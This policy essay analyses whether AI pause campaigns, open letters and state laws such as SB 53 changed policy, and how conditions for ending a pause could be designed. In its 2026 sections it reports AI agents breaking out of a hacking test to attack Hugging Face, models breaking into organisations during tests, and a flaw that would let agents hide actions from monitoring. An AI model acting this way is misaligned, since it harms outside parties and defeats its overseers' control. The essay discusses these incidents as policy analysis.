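If a campaign raised the chance of a government holding an AI summit from 60% to 80%, and the summit took place, there is a 25% chance that it would not have happened without the campaign. If a campaign raised an unusual bill's chance of reaching parliament from 1% to 20%, and the bill got there, the equivalent figure is 95%. Campaigners can therefore deserve a much larger share of the credit for a minor event than for a major one.

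### The open letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a six-month pause on 22 March 2023. Its staff wrote the text after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, and by the end of the month the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. It also had to remove false names from the list.

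Few of the early signatories expected companies to pause for six months. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of them and heard from 37, almost none of whom had much hope of a pause. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter he had signed. Many wanted to alert regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse for being careful. This was a student paper without peer review, and the people who replied may not be typical. But the interviews took place within about two months of the letter, before anyone could know that it would fail. They therefore support the later account of Max Tegmark, the institute's president, who said that September that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects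 on its impact*).

No leading company announced a pause in those six months. Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. A year after the letter, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote that companies had, if anything, sped up (Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*). But OpenAI may have complied unintentionally. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, which fits the view that the next big training runs were more than six months away anyway.

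The letter probably had more effect on public debate. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits it with helping make deep fears about AI respectable, and notes that the White House then obtained safety commitments from companies. In *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the letter, gives it "some credit" for the attention governments were paying to AI. But ChatGPT was less than four months old when the letter appeared, and GPT-4 had come out the week before, so politicians would have been asking questions about AI anyway. Aguirre also lists the European Union's AI Act among the developments of the following year, but the European Commission had proposed it in 2021. The letter could have influenced the rules for general-purpose models, which legislators were still negotiating, but not the decision to write a law.

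On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including top executives of the leading AI companies (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). The executives' signatures made it harder to dismiss the warning as the opinion of outsiders.

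The order of events limits how much the one-sentence May statement can have changed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* pointed to a new White House research plan that mentioned existential risk, a few months after the president's press secretary had laughed at the idea. The White House published that plan a week before the May statement, which therefore could not have influenced it, though the March letter might have. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Their joint statement that day already mentioned "existential threats", The Independent reported.

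Sunak responded publicly to the extinction statement and in June announced the first global AI safety summit, at which 28 countries promised to cooperate on safe development. The letter and the statement both came early enough to have helped bring the summit about, but Sunak was already discussing the danger with the companies, and nobody has shown that the summit depended on either one. The letter and the statement deserve some credit for the summit's emphasis on extreme risks, and probably less for the summit taking place.

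A third statement, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it, according to *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* by Lord Hunt, a British peer. Its signatories ranged from Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The first bills to ban superintelligence in Britain and the United States came 11 months later. By then AI agents had attacked real companies, so the bills' timing is weak evidence of the statement's effect. The sponsors may have found it easier to propose a ban once people from both American political parties had endorsed one.

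### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, relies on meetings more than open letters. Since late 2024 its staff have briefed members of parliament (MPs) and peers one at a time, then asked them to sign a statement. By 5 May 2026 it reported more than 160 meetings and 125 signatories, 93 of them in Westminster and 32 in the UK's devolved legislatures. It also reported that about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

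*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others and ranks it among the fastest in recent British history. ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three full-time advisers, while Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, recruited about 45. The ControlAI figures are the campaign's own, collected by lgonza. Both authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

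The ranking depends on whether peers are counted. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. About half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories are peers, so it recruited roughly 35 MPs a year, less than half the rate of the People's Pledge. But the People's Pledge had a popular cause and well-connected leaders, so ControlAI's record is impressive for such an unfamiliar subject. Politicians who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic, however, so ControlAI's 48.5% sign-up rate would probably fall if it could brief the rest.

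Signatories agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems, but they do not ask for a ban. An MP who supports only compulsory testing can sign, and the governing party had already promised some kind of regulation.

ControlAI's campaign has contributed directly to proposed legislation. It advised on an amendment that the Labour MP Alex Sobel and others proposed in March 2026, which would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It also drafted the bill to prohibit superintelligence that Sobel introduced on 8 September, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency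 of the G20 in 2027 to seek a treaty, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Without ControlAI, such a bill would almost certainly not have been introduced that week.

Government policy has moved much less. Burnham's government said the bill was not the right approach, and it has rejected an emergency "kill switch". Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said this one was unlikely to get far beyond its second reading, scheduled for 13 November. The campaign has mostly briefed politicians who do not run departments. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between October 2024 and December 2025, and about one with ControlAI, though not all of those companies were lobbying against regulation.

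### From SB 1047 to laws about disclosure

American states offer a better test because some of their bills became law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a safety plan, yearly outside audits and a way to shut the model down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass deaths or comparable damage.

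The Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode Justice, a youth group, were among the bill's sponsors, and more than 100 current and former AI company employees urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained several, and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, though small specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of academics to suggest an alternative.

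Their report, published in June 2025, favoured public disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener included these in a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. An earlier version would also have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it to match California's law.

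| Demand | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | No |

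The maximum penalties also fell. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused serious harm could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent on computing power to train the model. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation.

Advocates have a strong claim to credit for SB 53. Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, Encode sponsored both, and Newsom appointed his advisers in response to SB 1047. Without the campaign for SB 1047, California might still have passed some AI law, but probably not one about catastrophic risk so soon. The demands that would have let a regulator or court keep a model off the market did not become law. A state can now learn that a company has broken its own safety plan and fine it, but neither law lets officials order a pause.

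Industry opposition is a plausible reason for the losses, although both governors had other reasons too. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. That November the fund named its first target, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The fund came too late to affect New York's vote in June but could have influenced Hochul in December. President Trump could also have influenced her, since he signed an order that month threatening to sue states over their AI laws. She may also have wanted to spare companies two different sets of rules. Safety advocates have money too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

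### The summer of 2026

The US government restricted frontier models before the Hugging Face attack. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic later suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. These restrictions affected releases rather than training, but they were more forceful than anything an open letter had achieved. Officials were responding to a threat to computer systems they already knew they had to protect.

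On 4 June, before the attack, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company worried that AI might soon build its own successors.

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a set of hacking problems. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, citing OpenAI's account, reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server, gained higher privileges until they reached a machine with internet access, and concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. METR found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

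This incident was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, and Hugging Face disclosed it within days, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. No one was killed, but the incident confirmed the specific prediction that capable agents might break out of a test to reach a goal.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that 1,386 industry employees eventually signed, appeared less than two weeks after that disclosure. Encode helped organise it, and the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their main concern was automated AI research, which Anthropic had raised in June, so the attack can't be the only reason for the letter. Some signatories gave only qualified support. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking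 Machines, wanted companies to design the arrangements before the government stepped in.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cyber tests, and Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during them. OpenAI announced its two-week training pause on 18 August. Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had also paused some work but had already resumed most of it under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

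Staff warnings became more public that summer. In September Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of "gambling with our lives", according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Several senior safety staff also left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Departures without a stated reason are not evidence of protest, since people leave jobs for many reasons.

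ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, claims in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Coxon's warning woke up lawmakers around the world. It certainly helped campaigners get attention. But ControlAI had already drafted a bill and presented it to the prime minister's office, and Sobel introduced his in the same week that Coxon resigned. The resignation therefore probably did more to publicize the bill than to bring it about.

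The incidents contributed more to the August pauses than the arguments did. Campaigners asked for a pause from March 2023 to July 2026, and no leading company announced one. OpenAI then announced one about five weeks after its agents attacked another business. It would probably have suspended some work even if nobody had campaigned for a pause, as an airline might ground a plane after a crash. The comparison with 2023 is imperfect because the models of 2026 were far more capable and had begun to speed up AI research.

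Argument probably contributed more than the incidents did to the proposals and promises that followed. Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's November delay. A wait before using new models to build their successors addresses the danger that Anthropic described in June, but it would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack. The attack may still have made managers and investors more willing to accept the cost of waiting. In Britain, too, the incidents gave ControlAI an opportunity, which it could use quickly because it had a bill ready and dozens of politicians already knew the subject.

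### Whether the companies want something else

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts that opponents of the 2023 letters accused prominent signatories of trying to keep competitors out of the market for financial gain. Musk made the accusation easy to believe by launching xAI within months of asking others to pause, though most signatories had no AI company to protect.

The more general charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. A public company that has raised $81 billion can handle government tests, resident evaluators and a 90-day wait more easily than a smaller company trying to catch up. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas companies are debating AI rules in front of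 a suspicious public.

In October 2026 Politico revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Critics said this would cancel parts of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. An Anthropic policy lead then promised to revise the section on state laws, and Amodei's November essay took nearly the opposite position.

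Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, suggests a fair test of which position Anthropic really holds. He wants somebody to write the strong bill that Amodei describes and see whether the company supports it, Common Dreams reports. He predicts that it will not. Until someone tries this, the leaked draft is better evidence than the essay of what Anthropic was willing to work for, because the draft involved lobbying.

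Some critics also suspect that companies issue warnings to attract customers and investors. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's September essay came ten days before a new model and his November essay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. But Anthropic has so many launches and financial events that most dates are close to one. The blog lists four between September and November: a model release on 22 September, the public prospectus on 26 October, more models on 9 November and the listing on 19 November. Of the 91 days in those three months, 70 fall within 11 days of one of these events. If two essays were published on random days, both would fall that close to an event about 59% of the time.

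Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei announced the delay, but this does not settle the matter either, because the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day and funds that follow them had to buy it. In its prospectus, Anthropic had listed safety measures among the risks to investors because they could slow its progress relative to competitors. It would have had little reason to emphasise this if it wanted only to impress investors, although the law requires it to disclose such risks.

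The wish to stay ahead of rivals explains some proposals better than others. A joint slowdown would preserve a leading company's advantage, but a company that delays alone, as Anthropic did in November, gives some of its advantage away. Even if the motives are selfish, the warnings could still be true. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry about capture because they take the danger seriously. They fear that under Amodei's rules companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

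### Which problems gained attention

Cyber attacks and loss of control gained the most visibility from these campaigns and incidents. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by its ability to seriously damage British security by bypassing or disabling human authorities. ControlAI also presents the problem to politicians as a threat to national security. Ministers already have a duty to protect it, so the argument doesn't require a new moral theory.

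Other worries became less prominent, including some held by people who signed the 2023 letters. Signatories who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec mentioned unhealthy attachment to chatbots, a breakdown of trust and the concentration of power. Most of them did not expect an apocalypse. Critics at the time complained that the letters drew attention away from humanitarian and environmental harm.

There was no more progress on the hidden problems on Dai's list. None of the three statements, the state laws or the companies' pauses depended on whether an AI reasons well about ethics, or on where persuasion becomes manipulation. Sobel's bill comes closest to covering the gradual loss of human influence, because its definition includes an AI that can "displace" human authorities. But if ministers willingly handed over a few decisions each year, they might see no damage to national security and so have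 no reason to use the bill.

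## How the two strategies depend on each other

OpenAI's second pause of 2026 lasted 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company spent part of that time having AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, services OpenAI had misconfigured, and ways to communicate between systems that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. A pause can therefore reveal unknown problems if somebody uses it to look for them. But OpenAI was looking for escape routes, so its search would not have revealed a model that gives bad ethical advice.

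If the conditions for ending a pause cover only the problems visible to policymakers, companies will resume work with the hidden ones unsolved. Explaining a hidden problem also achieves little if the people listening cannot stop the system or do not want to. According to a commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, someone who understands such a problem must still explain it to policymakers, find a solution they can follow and convince them of it. The policymakers must then convince their constituents and act in time. The commenter thinks better explanations alone will probably end in "I told you so", and would rather work on getting officials to act quickly.

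A rule agreed in advance can shorten this process. Forlini reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, had committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached "Critical" risk. OpenAI had concluded in August that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Days earlier, according to Axios, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, though it later revealed that it had paused some work too. Companies can abandon such rules, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. But while a rule is in place, advocates need to show only that a model has reached the trigger, not that the danger justifies stopping.

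### Three ways to end a pause

A fixed end date puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants the pause to last longer. One objection to the six-month pause proposed in 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten, was that everyone would end it more or less where they started, or worse off. A hidden problem could block resumption only if somebody made it visible before the deadline and persuaded the parties to extend the pause. An extension would also depend on the voting rule. If the United States and China both had to agree to extend the pause, either could end it by refusing. The pause could instead continue until both agreed to end it, but few governments would sign a pause that a rival could prolong forever.

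A checklist of tests requires developers to prove safety only against the dangers it lists. Anyone worried about an unlisted danger must first persuade whoever controls the list to add it. OpenAI's pauses ended in roughly this way, with measures against problems its leaders already understood. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company strengthened its network controls, monitoring and alignment training during the two-week pause in August. It also set a higher security standard for the training environment before restarting its largest paused run.

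Even a listed problem can remain if nobody checks the developer's work. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

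A checklist would deal better with hidden problems if it also tested how well developers find them. In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky argues that scaling up safely after a pause would require a scientific understanding good enough to detect early warning signs of any catastrophic capability that developers could not yet guard against. He expects another pause might follow soon afterwards, and thinks the right sequence of small advances and pauses could last for decades. A regulator could test part of this understanding by secretly planting faults in a model. A developer that found only 6 of 20 would have a weak case for resuming, even if it had passed every other test. But the regulator could plant only kinds of fault that someone had already thought of.

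A general safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Safety-critical industries have long used such cases to argue that a system is acceptably safe to deploy (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so companies would also have to explain why a system is safe enough to train. Suppose a company can resume development only after independent reviewers accept its argument, and it claims that bad ethical advice from its model would do little harm because users would notice it. A reviewer could ask for evidence. If the company had none, the overlooked problem would block resumption even though nobody had listed it or knew how to solve it.

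This works only if the case must cover more than the dangers the company chooses. Anthropic's 2025 policy, since rewritten, called for a case that identified "the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals", as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). That wording leaves out slow dangers and any that do not come from a model's goals. Reviewers may also share the developer's blind spots. Nobody can prove that no unknown dangers exist, so a strict panel could make the pause permanent, and a lenient one might approve any argument that looked thorough.

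One compromise would require the developer to answer any objection that at least two of nine reviewers considered serious. A researcher with an obscure worry would then need to convince two specialists instead of a president or a legislative majority. Of the three designs, this one gives overlooked problems the best chance, because a problem doesn't have to be as easy to understand to cause a delay. It also depends most on the reviewers' quality and independence.

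### Where advocates would put their effort

Michael Dickens, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for pause advocacy in *Pausing AI is the best answer to post-alignment problems*. He argues that even if researchers solve alignment, problems such as concentration of power, the welfare of AIs and moral error will remain, and leaving even one unsolved could make the future catastrophically bad. A pause would give people time to work on all of them, including any that nobody has noticed. People who disagree about which problem matters most can also support the same pause. Dickens admits that advocating a pause may not be the most cost-effective choice, but he expects a pause to be easier than solving every problem quickly without one.

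The supporters' agreement might last only until they had to write the conditions for ending the pause. Dickens also suggests in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* that people might not use the extra time to solve problems such as AI welfare and wild animal suffering, because most care little about them, and that an aligned superintelligence might do better. This doubt would be weaker if more people came to see the problems during the pause, so his case for a pause depends partly on legibility work.

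Dai favours stopping too, writing in the comments on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that humanity "clearly shouldn't be attempting an AI transition now". He thinks stopping is the option least likely to have unforeseen complications, because it changes the world least. People could then search patiently for considerations they have missed, and resume only when they seem to have found the most important ones. Dai considers the difficulty of philosophy another reason to pause, and is puzzled that philosophers who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at around 10% do not make the same argument.

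Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, would rather have an international pause in two years than one now. He thinks the later pause might be ten times as beneficial because more capable AI could help solve the problems. His view is tentative, and he supports efforts that bring a pause closer. Dai replied that there could be more than one pause, and that an early one could set a precedent and build the institutions for the next. He also fears that AI will become good at science and persuasion before philosophy, in which case waiting would make the hidden problems harder. Davidson worries that an unproductive pause would make people less willing to pause again. Advocates could reduce that risk by having a list of neglected problems ready for researchers to work on.

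Legibility work appeals to people who want to achieve something without a treaty. Dickens thinks companies mostly ignore the problems that would remain after alignment, apart from a weak effort at Anthropic on a few of them, so a newcomer would have little competition. One commenter on Dai's post describes a research plan that needs no government, which is to work out how companies will probably attempt alignment and how that is most likely to go wrong, then explain this clearly enough to prevent the mistake. Another suggests working inside Anthropic to explain hidden problems to employees, and Dai hopes Carlsmith will do more of this.

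But if a hidden problem took decades to solve, no company could wait that long while its rivals continued. Successfully explaining the problem would then create a need for a coordinated pause.

The strategies can also conflict. Dai worries about a movement that sets out to solve problems such as AI welfare and manipulation without acknowledging early that they may require a long pause. Its members could build careers and reputations on their proposed solutions, and then have reason to resist concluding that only a pause would be enough. Dickens has noticed that research agendas on these problems rarely mention pausing, even to reject it. People drawing attention to overlooked problems could avoid this conflict by saying from the start how long a solution might take.

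Others would put their effort into known technical problems. A commenter on Dai's post thinks that leaders already understand that alignment is unsolved, but ignore it because they would lose too much by waiting. If so, researchers should make alignment require few enough sacrifices that leaders want it. Belrose's argument that alignment research needs capable models also supports continuing this work. Technical research can also strengthen the case for caution when it fails, as in another commenter's example of security research in which attacks on models keep succeeding and defences keep failing.

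Another option is to prepare for an incident. Danny Sawyer of Google signed *Pacing the Frontier* for roughly this reason, and ControlAI benefited from having a bill ready. But officials may let companies resume development as soon as they fix whatever caused the incident. A good plan would therefore include broader conditions for resuming, which advocates would have to draft beforehand.

### An example with illustrative numbers

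If every option takes one year of work, the tractability formula reduces to the change in the chance of success times the benefit. The benefit is how many percentage points success would cut from the risk of catastrophe. The table uses invented numbers to compare what a small team might achieve by campaigning for a long coordinated pause, making one hidden problem visible before deployment, or helping to solve one known problem in time.

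| | Chance of success without and with the team | Benefit if it succeeds | Value of the year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders hold back over visible problems** | | | |
| Pause advocacy | 5% and 5.5% | 20 | 0.10 |
| Legibility work | 30% and 34% | 2 | 0.08 |
| Technical work | 60% and 65% | 0 | 0 |
| **Leaders do not hold back** | | | |
| Pause advocacy | 1% and 1.05% | 20 | 0.01 |
| Legibility work | 30% and 34% | 0.1 | 0.004 |
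| Technical work | 60% and 65% | 1 | 0.05 |

If leaders hold back deployment, pause advocacy is the best use of the year, even though the chance of a pause is only about 1 in 20. Technical work adds no value in this case because leaders would have waited for the solution anyway. Dai might give it a negative value because it brings deployment forward.

If the halt assumption fails, technical work moves from last place to first, as it did in the deployment timeline earlier. Governments that ignore visible dangers are also unlikely to negotiate a pause. After reading Dai's post, one reader reported caring slightly less about protecting people from chemical, biological and nuclear threats involving AI. That shift would be a mistake in the cases in the lower half of the table.

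Somebody who is unsure whether the halt assumption holds can weight the two cases by their probabilities. With these numbers, pause advocacy is better than technical work if the assumption is at least 29% likely to hold. The choice between pause advocacy and legibility work is much more sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If the team could raise the chance of a pause to only 5.3%, its campaign would be worth 0.06, less than the 0.08 from legibility work. Nobody can estimate a campaign's effect to within a fifth of a percentage point, so this kind of calculation cannot show which of the two deserves more effort.

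Each strategy can change the value of the other. Suppose a pause would remove 17 points of risk if the problem stayed hidden and 27 if it became visible. With a 30% chance that the problem becomes visible, the average is 20, as in the table. If making the problem visible removes 1.5 points without a pause, it removes 11.5 with one, because the pause becomes 10 points more effective. At a 5% chance of a pause, the average benefit is 2, also as in the table. If an incident raised the chance of a pause to 30%, that benefit would rise to 4.5, and a year of legibility work would be worth 0.18. Legibility work is therefore most valuable when a pause has become likely and nobody has yet set the conditions for ending it.

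Pause advocates can make that work more useful through the conditions they propose for ending a pause. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, for example, has only an administrative condition for ending. Advocates could also ask that independent reviewers accept a developer's safety case before the developer resumes training. Companies would probably fight this condition harder than the existing one because it could delay them much longer.
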